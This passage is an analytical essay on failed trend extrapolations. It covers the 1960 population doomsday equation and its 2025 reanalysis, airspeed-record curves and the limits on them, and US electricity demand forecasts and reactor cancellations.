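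Von Foerster and his coauthors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. Their last reply in *Science*, in 1962, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", the distinction that Jevons's readers had missed. The original paper was conditional in the same way: population would approach infinity *if* it grew as it had for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. He and his students wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

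It is hard to say how seriously he meant all this. He had trained as a stage magician, and MacEachern observes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he never broke character. He once wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter and had to revise it hastily when the editors told him the letter was a joke. Others took the equation seriously. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides.

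### Why growth stopped accelerating

The coalition argument used only the difference between births and deaths, which hid a limit on growth. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that growth had risen because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because families were having more babies. If births stay at 35 per 1,000 people a year while deaths fall from 30 to 10, growth rises from 0.5% to 2.5% a year, which looks like the early part of a hyperbola. But even if nobody died, growth could not exceed 3.5%, a rate the formula passes in 1998. After that, the population could have stayed on the curve only if people had more children.

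People had fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the explanations researchers most often give: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents no longer needed several births to be confident that some children would survive. Lower child mortality is awkward for the formula because it first sped up population growth and later helped slow it.

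The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues asked for. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer. Von Foerster and colleagues had allowed for this. In their equation, the birth rate that holds a population steady is one divided by the average life span, so longer lives require an even lower rate.

### Redrawing the curve in 2025

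Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, reexamined the data by plotting $1/N$. If population $N$ grows hyperbolically, $1/N$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the doomsday date. Using modern estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he found such a line from about 1700 to 2000. Extrapolated, it reaches zero in 2030, close to the original doomsday date.

Before 1700 the line is about four times less steep. Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve reaches infinity in the year 3130, so a forecaster in 1700 with his data would have been wrong by eleven centuries. This undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I, and the idea that one law had governed two thousand years of growth. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

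The date was also less certain than an error of 5.5 years implies. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried doomsday dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and could make all three fit by slightly adjusting the exponent $k$. The error margin in the 1960 paper assumed that the formula was correct.

After 2000 the data bend away from Yakovenko's line. He replaces the hyperbola with

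$$N = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $t_s$ is 2030 and $\tau$ is 32 years. Far from 2030 this is almost the old formula, but the $\tau^2$ keeps the denominator above zero, so the curve has a peak instead of an infinity. It reaches 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations' central projection has a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

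Yakovenko's forecast has the same weakness as the one it corrects. The steep fall after 2030 mirrors the rise before it because $(t_s - t)^2$ is the same on both sides, but the data to 2023 do not require this symmetry. Growth would have to average only about 0.3% a year from the 2023 total of 8.06 billion for the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* already puts the population at about 8.3 billion, although the World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly lower than the UN's. He allows that the decline might come a decade or two late and thinks this would matter little on the scale of human history, but it would matter a great deal to anyone planning schools or pensions.

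Friday, 13 November 2026 passed with the world's population some way short of infinity.

### People, ideas and machines that do research

The coalition argument has a more interesting descendant, in which population growth and technical progress drive each other. Yakovenko writes the loop as two equations. Let $F$ stand for knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{F}{C_F}N, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{N}{C}F$$

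with $C_F$ and $C$ constants. In the first equation, better technology lets the population grow faster. In the second, more people improve technology faster. Together they make the growth rate rise in step with $N$, apart from a constant, and that is enough to produce a hyperbola.

The blogger Scott Alexander used this loop in 2019 to explain the economy as well. For most of history, he argued, people lived near subsistence, so extra output supported more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output further. World economic growth sped up for as long as this continued. Around 1960, population growth stopped accelerating and the economy's doubling time stopped shrinking. Alexander thought the change in population growth explained the change in the economy. The first equation no longer held, because richer societies had stopped turning their wealth into more children. They bought machines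 instead, which could not come up with new ideas. If an AI system could do research, societies could turn wealth into researchers again, and growth could resume accelerating until it met some other bottleneck.

Alexander called the argument very speculative, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The break that Yakovenko finds around 1700 suggests that the loop did not run smoothly through history. If fossil fuels caused the change, then cheap energy, rather than a larger number of inventors, explains some of the acceleration. Population, knowledge and fuel use all rose together, so we cannot tell from a good fit to the total which was responsible. Economic data for earlier centuries are also sparse, and Alexander's chart of income per person left out the periods when incomes fell.

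Population is also only loosely linked to research. Most inventions come from a few rich countries, where population growth slowed earlier than in the world as a whole. But a growing share of people in those countries have gone into research, which should have offset some of the slowdown. Alexander acknowledged this, and also that researchers make the easy discoveries first.

How much harder discoveries become is probably the crux. Suppose the number of machine researchers $M$ is proportional to $F$, and that

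$$\frac{dF}{dt} = c\,M^{\lambda}F^{\phi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} \propto F^{\lambda + \phi}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\phi$ is lower the faster ideas become harder to find. If $\lambda + \phi$ is greater than 1, growth accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate declines even though the number of researchers keeps rising. Yakovenko's second equation sets both exponents to 1, which builds in the acceleration. Machine researchers could therefore restore the loop without restoring hyperbolic growth. They would also need chips, electricity and experiments, and the supply of any of these might stop keeping pace, as births did.

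Hyperbolic population growth began around 1700 in Yakovenko's data, although von Foerster and colleagues traced it back to the time of Christ. The growth rate peaked within a few years of their 1960 forecast, and world population fell below the hyperbolic curve soon after 1993. The trend broke because the gap between births and deaths stopped widening when families chose to have fewer children.

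## Aircraft and spacecraft speeds

Six months after von Foerster and colleagues published their doomsday equation, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described a curve for the speed of human travel that also rose to infinity. He concluded from it that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

### The Air Force curve of 1953

According to Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), staff at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve in 1953 to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. The curve covered successive means of transport, starting with a person walking at 4 miles an hour and a horse galloping at 30. Locomotives went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes went from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s.

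Air Force officers extended the curve and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, about 28,000 km/h, late in 1957. They expected one to reach escape velocity, the roughly 40,000 km/h needed to leave Earth for good, soon afterwards. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959.

Experts did much worse at first. Shortly after Sputnik, I. M. Levitt, the director of the Fels Planetarium, expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. In early 1958, Look magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin reached orbit in April 1961. But the sources for Look's new timetable, printed in January 1960, correctly expected people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. By then, well-informed people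 could see what the American and Soviet governments were building.

It is hard to know how much credit the curve deserves, because Stine was writing four years after Sputnik. Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* tells the same story by quoting the science fiction writer Damien Broderick, who knew Stine's article, so the accounts may not be independent.

The 1957 date also doesn't follow from aircraft speeds alone. The official airspeed record at the end of 1953 was 1,215 km/h. Orbital velocity is 23 times as fast, or four and a half doublings. In the two decades after the war, the record doubled about every eleven years, and at that pace aircraft would have reached orbital velocity in about 2003. To get 1957, the officers must have put rockets on the same curve as aircraft or bent the curve sharply upward. Kelly writes that none of the necessary technology existed in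 1953, but German V-2 rockets had flown at more than 5,000 km/h during the war, and American engineers were already working on an intercontinental missile. The officers probably knew about both.

Stine took the extrapolation much further. The curve bent upward even on a logarithmic speed scale, so speed was growing faster than exponentially. He then plotted time on a reversed logarithmic scale too, and the curve still bent upward. A hyperbola becomes a straight line on such a plot if the time scale counts down to the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity. He admitted he had no idea how anyone would travel at near-infinite speed, but inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way. By the same method, he expected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

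A run of past breakthroughs is some evidence that another will come, but poor evidence that one will overturn the speed-of-light limit. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, also objected that the curve merely linked "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories".

### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record is a cleaner test, because it covers only aircraft and has fixed rules. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, or FAI, certifies it. A British Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h in November 1945, and FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)* gives 3,331.507 km/h for a Lockheed YF-12A on 1 May 1965. Over those 19.5 years, the growth rate and doubling time were

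$$k = \frac{\ln(3331.5/976)}{19.5} \approx 6.3\% \text{ a year}, \qquad T_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{k} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

The table compares this trend with some of the records. The figures for 1959 and 1962 come from the Speed Record Club's *Outright Air Speed Records*, and the one for 1976 comes from Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a manned aircraft*.

| Date | Aircraft | Record (km/h) | Trend (km/h) |
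|---|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 976 | 976 |
| October 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre | 1,215 | 1,610 |
| October 1959 | Mikoyan E-66 | 2,388 | 2,360 |
| July 1962 | Mikoyan E-166 | 2,681 | 2,790 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | 3,530 | 6,770 |
| May 2026 | No new record | 3,530 | 156,000 |

If this trend had continued, aircraft would have passed orbital velocity in 1999 and escape velocity in 2004, and would now fly at nearly four times escape velocity. The exact figure means little, because starting from the 1953 record instead gives a doubling time of eight years and a speed of about 700,000 km/h in 2026.

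After 1965 the official speed record rose by only 0.5% a year, and it has not risen since 1976. Air & Space's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* describes how Eldon Joersz and George Morgan had to fly the 1976 record twice, because cloud on the first day kept observers from verifying their altitude. In 1984, Murthy and Staib's *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* still compared eight forecasting models, though a constant would have best predicted the official record since then.

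### One envelope over several technologies

Stine had noticed the same succession of S-shaped curves that Astral Codex Ten sees in the airspeed record, with each technology levelling off as another takes over. A line drawn over the tops of the curves is called an envelope. If each technology has a ceiling $m$ times as high as the last, and a new one arrives every $\tau$ years, the envelope grows at the rate

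$$k = \frac{\ln m}{\tau}$$

If a new technology arrives every 22 years with a speed ceiling four times as high as the last, top speed doubles every eleven years on average, even though no single technology grows exponentially for long. The trend continues only while successors arrive on time and raise the ceiling by the same factor. If one is late, top speed stops rising, and for years nobody can tell whether the successor is delayed or will never come.

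Kelly uses the same picture to argue that a long-run trend can outlast every technology in it. Aircraft fit his argument awkwardly. Propeller aircraft reached about 755 km/h in 1939, and jets eventually reached 3,530 km/h. (The FAI classes the YF-12A's engine as a turbojet and Speed Record Club classes it as a turbo-ramjet, so Astral Codex Ten's term "ramjets" is imprecise.) Rockets came next and were much faster, but they took over only travel into space, while jets continued to carry airline passengers.

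One rocket aircraft, the American X-15, did keep up with the trend. In 1967 it flew at 7,274 km/h, a speed the trend does not reach until 1977. It is not in the table because a bomber carried it into the air, and Guinness World Records counts only aircraft that can take off and land under their own power.

Crewed spacecraft levelled off as well, at a higher speed. The Apollo 10 crew reached 39,897 km/h in May 1969, and according to Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026), nobody has gone faster. The Artemis II astronauts came within about 200 km/h of that speed in April 2026, on their way back from the Moon. (One of them told reporters that the onboard screens had shown 48,021 km/h, but NASA's figure was 39,692.)

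### What physics ruled out

Air heats up when it comes to rest against the front of an aircraft. If the surrounding air has temperature $T$ in kelvins and the aircraft flies at Mach number $M$, the temperature at the nose is about

$$T_0 = T\,(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

High in the stratosphere, $T$ is about 218 K, or −55 °C. At Mach 2 the nose reaches about 120 °C, close to the limit that ordinary aluminium alloys can withstand for long periods. At the SR-71's Mach 3.3 it reaches 420 °C, so Lockheed had to build the aircraft mostly out of titanium. At twice that speed the formula gives about 1,840 °C, which would melt titanium. The X-15 flew at Mach 6.7 only briefly, and the heat still burned through part of its lower tail fin.

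Spacecraft withstand much more heat than aircraft, but for minutes rather than hours. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026) reports that Artemis II's heat shield had to withstand up to 2,760 °C during a re-entry of less than 14 minutes. The shield on the uncrewed Artemis I had cracked and lost charred material in 2022. IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records* explains that NASA therefore chose a gentler path through the atmosphere for the crewed flight, which kept the astronauts from breaking the speed record.

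Drag is the other difficulty. In air of a given density it rises with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube. Pilots can fly higher, where the air is thinner, but a jet engine needs air to burn its fuel. A rocket carries its own oxygen and pays for it in weight. Its change in speed is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass at launch and $m_1$ the mass once the propellant has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to drag and gravity. With kerosene, whose exhaust leaves at about 3.3 km/s, the rocket must weigh 17 times as much at launch as at the end. Doubling $\Delta v$ squares that ratio, to about 300. A speed that doubled every eleven years would thus require a mass ratio that squared every eleven years.

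Crewed aircraft also face a speed limit that no engine can remove. Above orbital velocity, an aircraft has to push itself downward to stay in the atmosphere. At 156,000 km/h it would need a downward force 29 times its own weight, which would subject the crew to 29 g. Uncrewed probes in space do not face this limit, and in 2024 NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h by falling towards the Sun.

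Physical limits would therefore have ended the airspeed trend around 1999, three doublings after the YF-12A. But the trend broke before completing the first of those doublings, at speeds the X-15 had already shown to be possible.

### What governments stopped buying

Most of the record-breaking aircraft were military, and the record was part of the Cold War. It passed from the Soviet Union to the United States and back between October 1959 and July 1962. When the United States regained it with the YF-12A in 1965, President Johnson announced the news himself the same afternoon.

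By then air forces had less use for speed. An intercontinental missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour and needs no crew. In the early 1960s Aerospace, the American industry's magazine, described the intercontinental bomber as probably "the last large military aircraft to be produced in quantity". In 1961 President Kennedy reduced the B-70, a bomber designed for Mach 3, to a research programme, and only two flew. The later B-2 flies slower than sound and relies on being hard to detect by radar.

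The race to the Moon ended in a similar way. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in 1966 and about 1% in 1975, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. Engineers knew how to send people back, but for half a century no government paid for it.

### Concorde

Airlines seemed likely to provide another market for supersonic aircraft. Romberg of the Boeing Airplane Company wrote in a paper from around 1960 that supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and airlines took out options on more than seventy. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's larger competitor to Concorde. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in 1973, and most other airlines followed. Only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the state-owned British Airways and Air France.

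Concorde worked well technically, cruising at 2,124 km/h and crossing the Atlantic in about half the usual time. But at Mach 2 it produced only about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 at its normal speed. It had only about 100 seats and burned at least three times as much fuel per seat as the 747. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, just before it entered service in 1976. Enough passengers would pay to fly on it to sustain a few transatlantic routes, provided that taxpayers covered the aircraft's development costs. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, and the two airlines that flew Concorde retired it in 2003.

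Kelly quotes the IBM engineer Carl Anderson, who said in 2009 that the performance of aircraft grew exponentially "until they reached the speed of sound". The official speed record later rose to more than three times the speed of sound. But Anderson was right about airliners, except for Concorde and a short-lived Soviet rival. Passengers today fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s.

Noise restricted the market further. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after public complaints about annoyance and damage from military sonic booms, according to Aerospace America. That left Concorde mainly with routes over the sea. The ban is a political limit, and the government is now reconsidering it. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) describes a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposal to allow any flight whose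 boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, compared with about 2 for Concorde.

One way to meet that standard is to keep the boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a boom bends upward as it descends from the cold stratosphere into warmer air. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the boom turns back before it gets there. In still air, that allows about Mach 1.15 at cruising height, or 1,225 km/h, which is a third faster than an ordinary airliner and almost exactly the airspeed record of 1953.

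Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that Boom Supersonic flew its small XB-1 test aircraft at supersonic speed over land in February 2025, and that the FAA cleared Hermeus for supersonic tests in 2026. NASA is testing an aircraft shaped to produce a quiet thump instead of a boom. The FAA still has to write noise rules for take-off and landing, and it hopes to finish both sets by mid-2027. Lifting the ban would remove one obstacle, but manufacturers would still have to find enough passengers willing to pay for the extra fuel.

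Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but the airspeed record began doubling every eleven years only in 1945. The Air Force drew its speed curve in 1953, and Stine extended it to infinity in 1961. The record fell behind its trend after 1965 and stopped rising in 1976 because government demand for faster crewed aircraft fell.

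## Electricity and energy use in the United States

American power companies had a longer and steadier trend to extrapolate than the Air Force did. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* reports that electricity use grew 12% a year from 1900 to 1920 and then 7% a year until 1973. At 7%, it doubled every ten years and grew about 36-fold between 1920 and 1973. Planners expected the doubling to continue and ordered power plants accordingly.

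The industry advertised the rule to its customers. The Roots of Progress' *More power to you* reproduces a 1959 Los Angeles Times advertisement that promised flying cars, automatic bed-makers and twice as much electricity in ten years, of which only the electricity arrived.

Had output kept growing at 7% after 1973, by 2000 it would have multiplied by

$$1.07^{27} \approx 6.2$$

It doubled instead, which works out at 2.6% a year, and left the country generating about a third of what the rule required. (The Roots of Progress adds that growth in these years only kept up with population. That is true of total energy use. But the population grew by about a third, so electricity use per person rose by half.)

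### Why demand doubled every decade

Cheaper electricity led people to use more of it, higher demand justified larger power plants, and larger plants made electricity cheaper still. Samuel Insull's Chicago company installed a 5-megawatt steam turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt unit in 1929. Other utilities bought units of 1,000 megawatts in 1965 and 1,300 megawatts in 1972. Some of the saving came from geometry, since a steam pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam. A large turbine also needed fewer staff than two small ones.

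Engineers also got more electricity from each ton of fuel. Thomas Edison's first station, in 1882, turned 2.5% of the energy in its coal into electricity. By the 1960s the best plants converted 40% and the average plant about 33%. Hirsh and Sovacool put the household price at 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, both in 2004 dollars. The price fell by an average of about 5% a year for 78 years, and manufacturers kept producing new appliances that used the cheaper power.

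Regulation helped too. State commissions protected each utility from competitors and let it earn a fairly certain return on its investments, so it could borrow cheaply to build. A high demand forecast justified a larger investment, and while costs were falling, nobody had much reason to question the forecast.

The 7% is the sum of three growth rates, because electricity output equals total energy use, times the share of that energy that goes into power plants, times the plants' efficiency. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) gives 3.6% a year for total energy in the official forecast of 1972, which was close to its growth over the previous two decades. The paper also reproduces a chart by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who later founded the utilities' research institute, in which the share going to electricity grew 2.6% a year. Those two rates add up to 6.2%, and rising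 efficiency can account for most of the rest.

Starr projected the share of US energy used to generate electricity by extending it in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This gave 50% for 2000, when the actual share was 33%. His line reaches 100% in about 2027, after which power plants would need more energy than the whole country used. Craig and colleagues note that Starr did not consider where this limit might take effect.

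### What weakened before 1973

The efficiency of steam power plants stalled first. Even a perfect engine running on steam at 540 °C, with cooling water at 27 °C, could convert only 63% of the heat into work, so a plant that was already 40% efficient could never repeat the sixteenfold gain made since Edison. The most efficient plants also broke down so often that managers stopped ordering them and went back to less efficient ones. Generating units then stopped getting larger, because those above about 1,000 megawatts suffered from distorted turbine blades and furnace problems.

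Relative to other goods, electricity became about a quarter cheaper between 1948 and 1968. Its relative price then stayed roughly flat until 1973, and by 1983 it had returned to its 1948 level. For decades, savings from better machines had offset the rising cost of labour and materials. When the Arab oil embargo raised fuel prices in 1973, the utilities had no such savings left and had to ask their regulators for higher rates. In an earlier book, Hirsh argued that most managers did not recognise, or did not want to believe, how serious their technical problems were, and concentrated on finance and public relations.

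Demand kept growing at the old pace for several years after the technology had stalled, probably because households were still buying the appliances that earlier price cuts had made affordable. Those purchases would slow once most households had the appliances. Air conditioning reached California's Sacramento valley in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household there had it. The California Energy Commission reasoned that homes that already had air conditioning would not add to demand by installing it again, and correctly forecast slower growth. Electricity use for home air conditioning in the state hardly changed between 1975 and 1999.

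The economy slowed as well. In the 1950s and 1960s, electricity use had grown nearly twice as fast as the economy. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) compares forecasts that imply each 1% of economic growth adds only 0.65% to 0.9% to electricity demand. At those rates, even a return to 4% economic growth would not have restored 7% growth in electricity use.

### The forecasters' slow retreat

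In 1972 the Interior Department forecast that the United States would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.) In 1975, after the oil embargo, the department cut its forecast to 172 exajoules. The country actually used 103 exajoules in 2000.

More elaborate methods did not help much. In 1979 the economists Dale Jorgenson and Edward Hudson used a statistical model of the economy to forecast that the United States would use 168 exajoules of energy in 2000. They predicted energy prices about right but still overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Craig and colleagues report that models of this type give the correct consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models relied on data from years when energy was cheap and nobody had tried very hard to save it, so they understated how far people could cut back.

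The oldest of these forecasts was the closest. In 1963 Hans Landsberg and his co-workers at Resources for the Future, a research institute, expected the United States to use 141 exajoules of energy in 2000. Their forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because they underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s, and the errors canceled.

Hardly any forecasts of US energy use were too low. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins projected a path that came very close to the actual total for 2000. In a survey that Craig and colleagues reproduce, experts who favoured nuclear power gave his work an E for quality, the lowest grade, while those who favoured renewables gave it an A−. Lovins deserves credit for seeing how much energy Americans could save, but his path was already falling by 2000, when actual consumption was rising, and he projected that renewables would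 supply 26% of the total, when they supplied 7%.

The utilities' own forecasts show most clearly how slowly expectations changed. Every year the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) collected and added up their ten-year projections. On a chart, each year's line starts near the latest actual figure and rises less steeply than the line before it, so the lines spread out like a fan. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) compared these projections with forecasts from simple statistical models to see whether the utilities should have done better.

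The middle column of the table gives the forecasts as NREL, the government's renewable energy laboratory, charted them. The right-hand column shows what a planner would have forecast by averaging growth over the previous ten years. It assumes that demand grew exactly 7% a year up to 1973 and 2.5% a year afterwards.

| Year of forecast | Utilities' ten-year forecast (% a year) | Average of previous ten years (% a year) |
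|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1978 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1979 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1981 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1982 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 1983 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1984 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Real growth was less steady than this, and the utilities may not have made any such calculation. But their forecasts changed as if planners looked only at the previous ten years, so that each new year of slow growth replaced a fast one until, after a decade, no fast years were left. A forecast made in 1977 implied that demand would grow 74% by 1987. At the 2.4% a year that Hirsh and Sovacool give for the three decades after 1973, it would have grown 27%.

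In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) reviewed fifty years of expert predictions and coined the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping a core assumption after newer data have contradicted it. Forecasters often do this because they took the assumption from an older study or from specialists in another field. Ascher thought core assumptions mattered more to accuracy than the choice of method, and the econometric forecasts of the 1970s support him.

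The utilities had some excuse. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors of 1974 to 1983 to an unexpectedly slow economy, and to energy prices that either stayed high for longer than the utilities expected or affected demand more than they realised. It was reasonable to wonder in 1975 whether the slump would pass, but less so by 1980, after a second oil shock.

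By the late 1980s the error had changed sign. Demand ran slightly above the forecasts from 1987 until the recession of 1991, and the utilities raised them only cautiously. Hudson points out that they now had a motive to forecast too little, because a low figure spared them pressure to commit themselves to large plants. He also doubted NERC's claim of an 80% chance that peak demand would grow between 0.7% and 2.9% a year in the 1990s, since NERC's own forecast of a decade earlier had been 4%. (Even the direction of the error can be hard to judge. A correspondent in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* objected to the charge that NERC underestimated growth, because its forecasts assume average temperatures and a hot summer raises the peak.)

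Koomey, Craig and colleagues complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003) that forecasters rarely look back at their old work. Landsberg did, and concluded that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing".

### A hundred cancelled reactors

A forecast error is expensive when a plant takes ten years to build. A utility that plans for 7% annual growth will have 97% more capacity after a decade. If demand grows only 2.6% a year, the utility needs just 29% more, so it ends up with about 50% more capacity than it can use. Slower growth also makes large units harder to match to demand. A 14,000-megawatt system growing at 7% a year needs a new 1,000-megawatt reactor every year, but at 2.5% it needs one roughly every three years.

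Nuclear power depended on the 7% rule more than any other technology did. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated the industry, published a projection of electricity demand that Craig and colleagues describe as a way to sell reactors. By the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, roughly ten times the actual number. *Nuclear fallout* (2010) counts 259 orders for American reactors from 1955 to 2005, of which 132 led to an operating licence and 124 were cancelled.

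The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examines the first hundred reactor cancellations, from 1972 to 1982. The cancelled reactors made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity that utilities had ever ordered. Cancelling them cost about $10 billion, nearly 7% of what the industry spent on building power plants in that period. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts for about half the reactors, trouble raising money for 44, changing regulations for 37 and cheaper alternatives for 18, often giving more than one reason for the same reactor. Utility commissions usually passed most of the loss on to electricity customers and taxpayers.

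These causes made one another worse. High interest rates and new safety rules made reactors more expensive, which raised electricity prices and so reduced the demand the reactors were meant to meet. Utilities short of cash could then cite lower demand forecasts to justify stopping construction.

The worst case was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest that started five reactors in the 1970s because it expected demand to keep growing rapidly. The reactors' estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion, and the group finished only one. It abandoned two others in 1982 and defaulted the following year on the $2.25 billion of bonds that had paid for them, which was then the largest municipal default in American history.

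### The Henry Adams curve

The historian Henry Adams noticed the doubling long before utilities treated it as a rule. Early in the 20th century he proposed a "law of acceleration" in human affairs, using coal as evidence. He estimated that the useful power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is a 64-fold increase, of which better engines accounted for a factor of three or four. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer, halved it for each earlier decade, and reached 234 horsepower for 1835, which seemed about right to him. Extending the trend, he supposed that Americans living in 2000 would control unlimited power.

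J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, revived the idea in his book about why flying cars never arrived. His "Henry Adams curve" shows usable energy growing about 7% a year over roughly three centuries, with 3% from population growth, 2% from efficiency and 2% from energy use per person. In his chart of the United States, energy use per person follows the 2% trend until the 1970s and then goes flat. Another fifty years of 2% growth would have multiplied it by 2.7. Hall blames the flattening on regulation, above all of nuclear power, and on a culture that came to see using energy as wrong in itself. He argues that many expected technologies, including flying cars, failed to appear because they needed a great deal of energy.

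The full 7% annual growth could not have lasted in any case, because American population growth, which last averaged 3% a year before the Civil War, had fallen to little more than 1% by the 1960s. Hall's claim about the 2% growth per person is stronger, and he has some evidence for it. In 1976 California barred new reactor sites until someone solved the waste problem, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. Utilities said that regulation contributed to more than a third of the reactor cancellations.

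The timing fits Hall's explanation, regulation, less well. Power plants stopped becoming more efficient in the 1960s, before most of the rules he objects to. The country also had a surplus of electricity in the 1980s, and utilities were cancelling reactors partly because they could not find customers for the power. If regulation had held supply below what people wanted, there should have been a shortage.

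Hall could reply that cheap nuclear power would have created its own demand, as cheap coal did in Jevons's account. Hudson reports that by 1993 electricity cost less in constant dollars than it had thirty years earlier, yet demand was growing by only 2% or 3% a year. This is evidence against the idea that high prices alone ended the trend. It is not conclusive, because the fast growth came in decades when prices were falling, and nobody knows how much electricity Americans would have used at a fifth of the price.

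Efficiency explains part of the slowdown. A new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1970s and about 500 in 2001, although it was larger. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures* describes a 1990 forecast that came within 1.4% of actual energy use in 2000 but overestimated electricity and oil prices by about 25%. People used about as much energy as predicted even though it was cheaper than expected, so something other than price was limiting their use.

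But efficiency had also improved by 2% a year while energy use per person was rising, as Hall's own breakdown assumes. This effect, known as the Jevons paradox, probably weakened because most American households had heating, refrigeration and cars by the 1970s. A family that already keeps its food cold spends the savings from a better refrigerator on something else that may need little energy. Hall would call this a failure to invent new uses for power, and he may be right, but that is a different failure from overregulating the supply.

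### Computers, flat demand and data centres

Computers looked like a major new source of electricity demand, but a 1999 estimate greatly overstated how much they used. The energy analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet took about 13% of American electricity and could take half within a decade. They assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the components and found that a computer and its monitor drew closer to 150 watts, and that all office and network equipment together used about 3% of the country's electricity.

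The forecast depended heavily on the starting share. If total demand grew 2.5% a year, computers' electricity use would have needed to grow 17% a year to go from 13% of demand to half in a decade, or 36% a year if they started at 3%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (2002) mentions a paper by Koomey and others on how analysts and journalists had helped spread such false figures. Utilities and investors had widely repeated this one.

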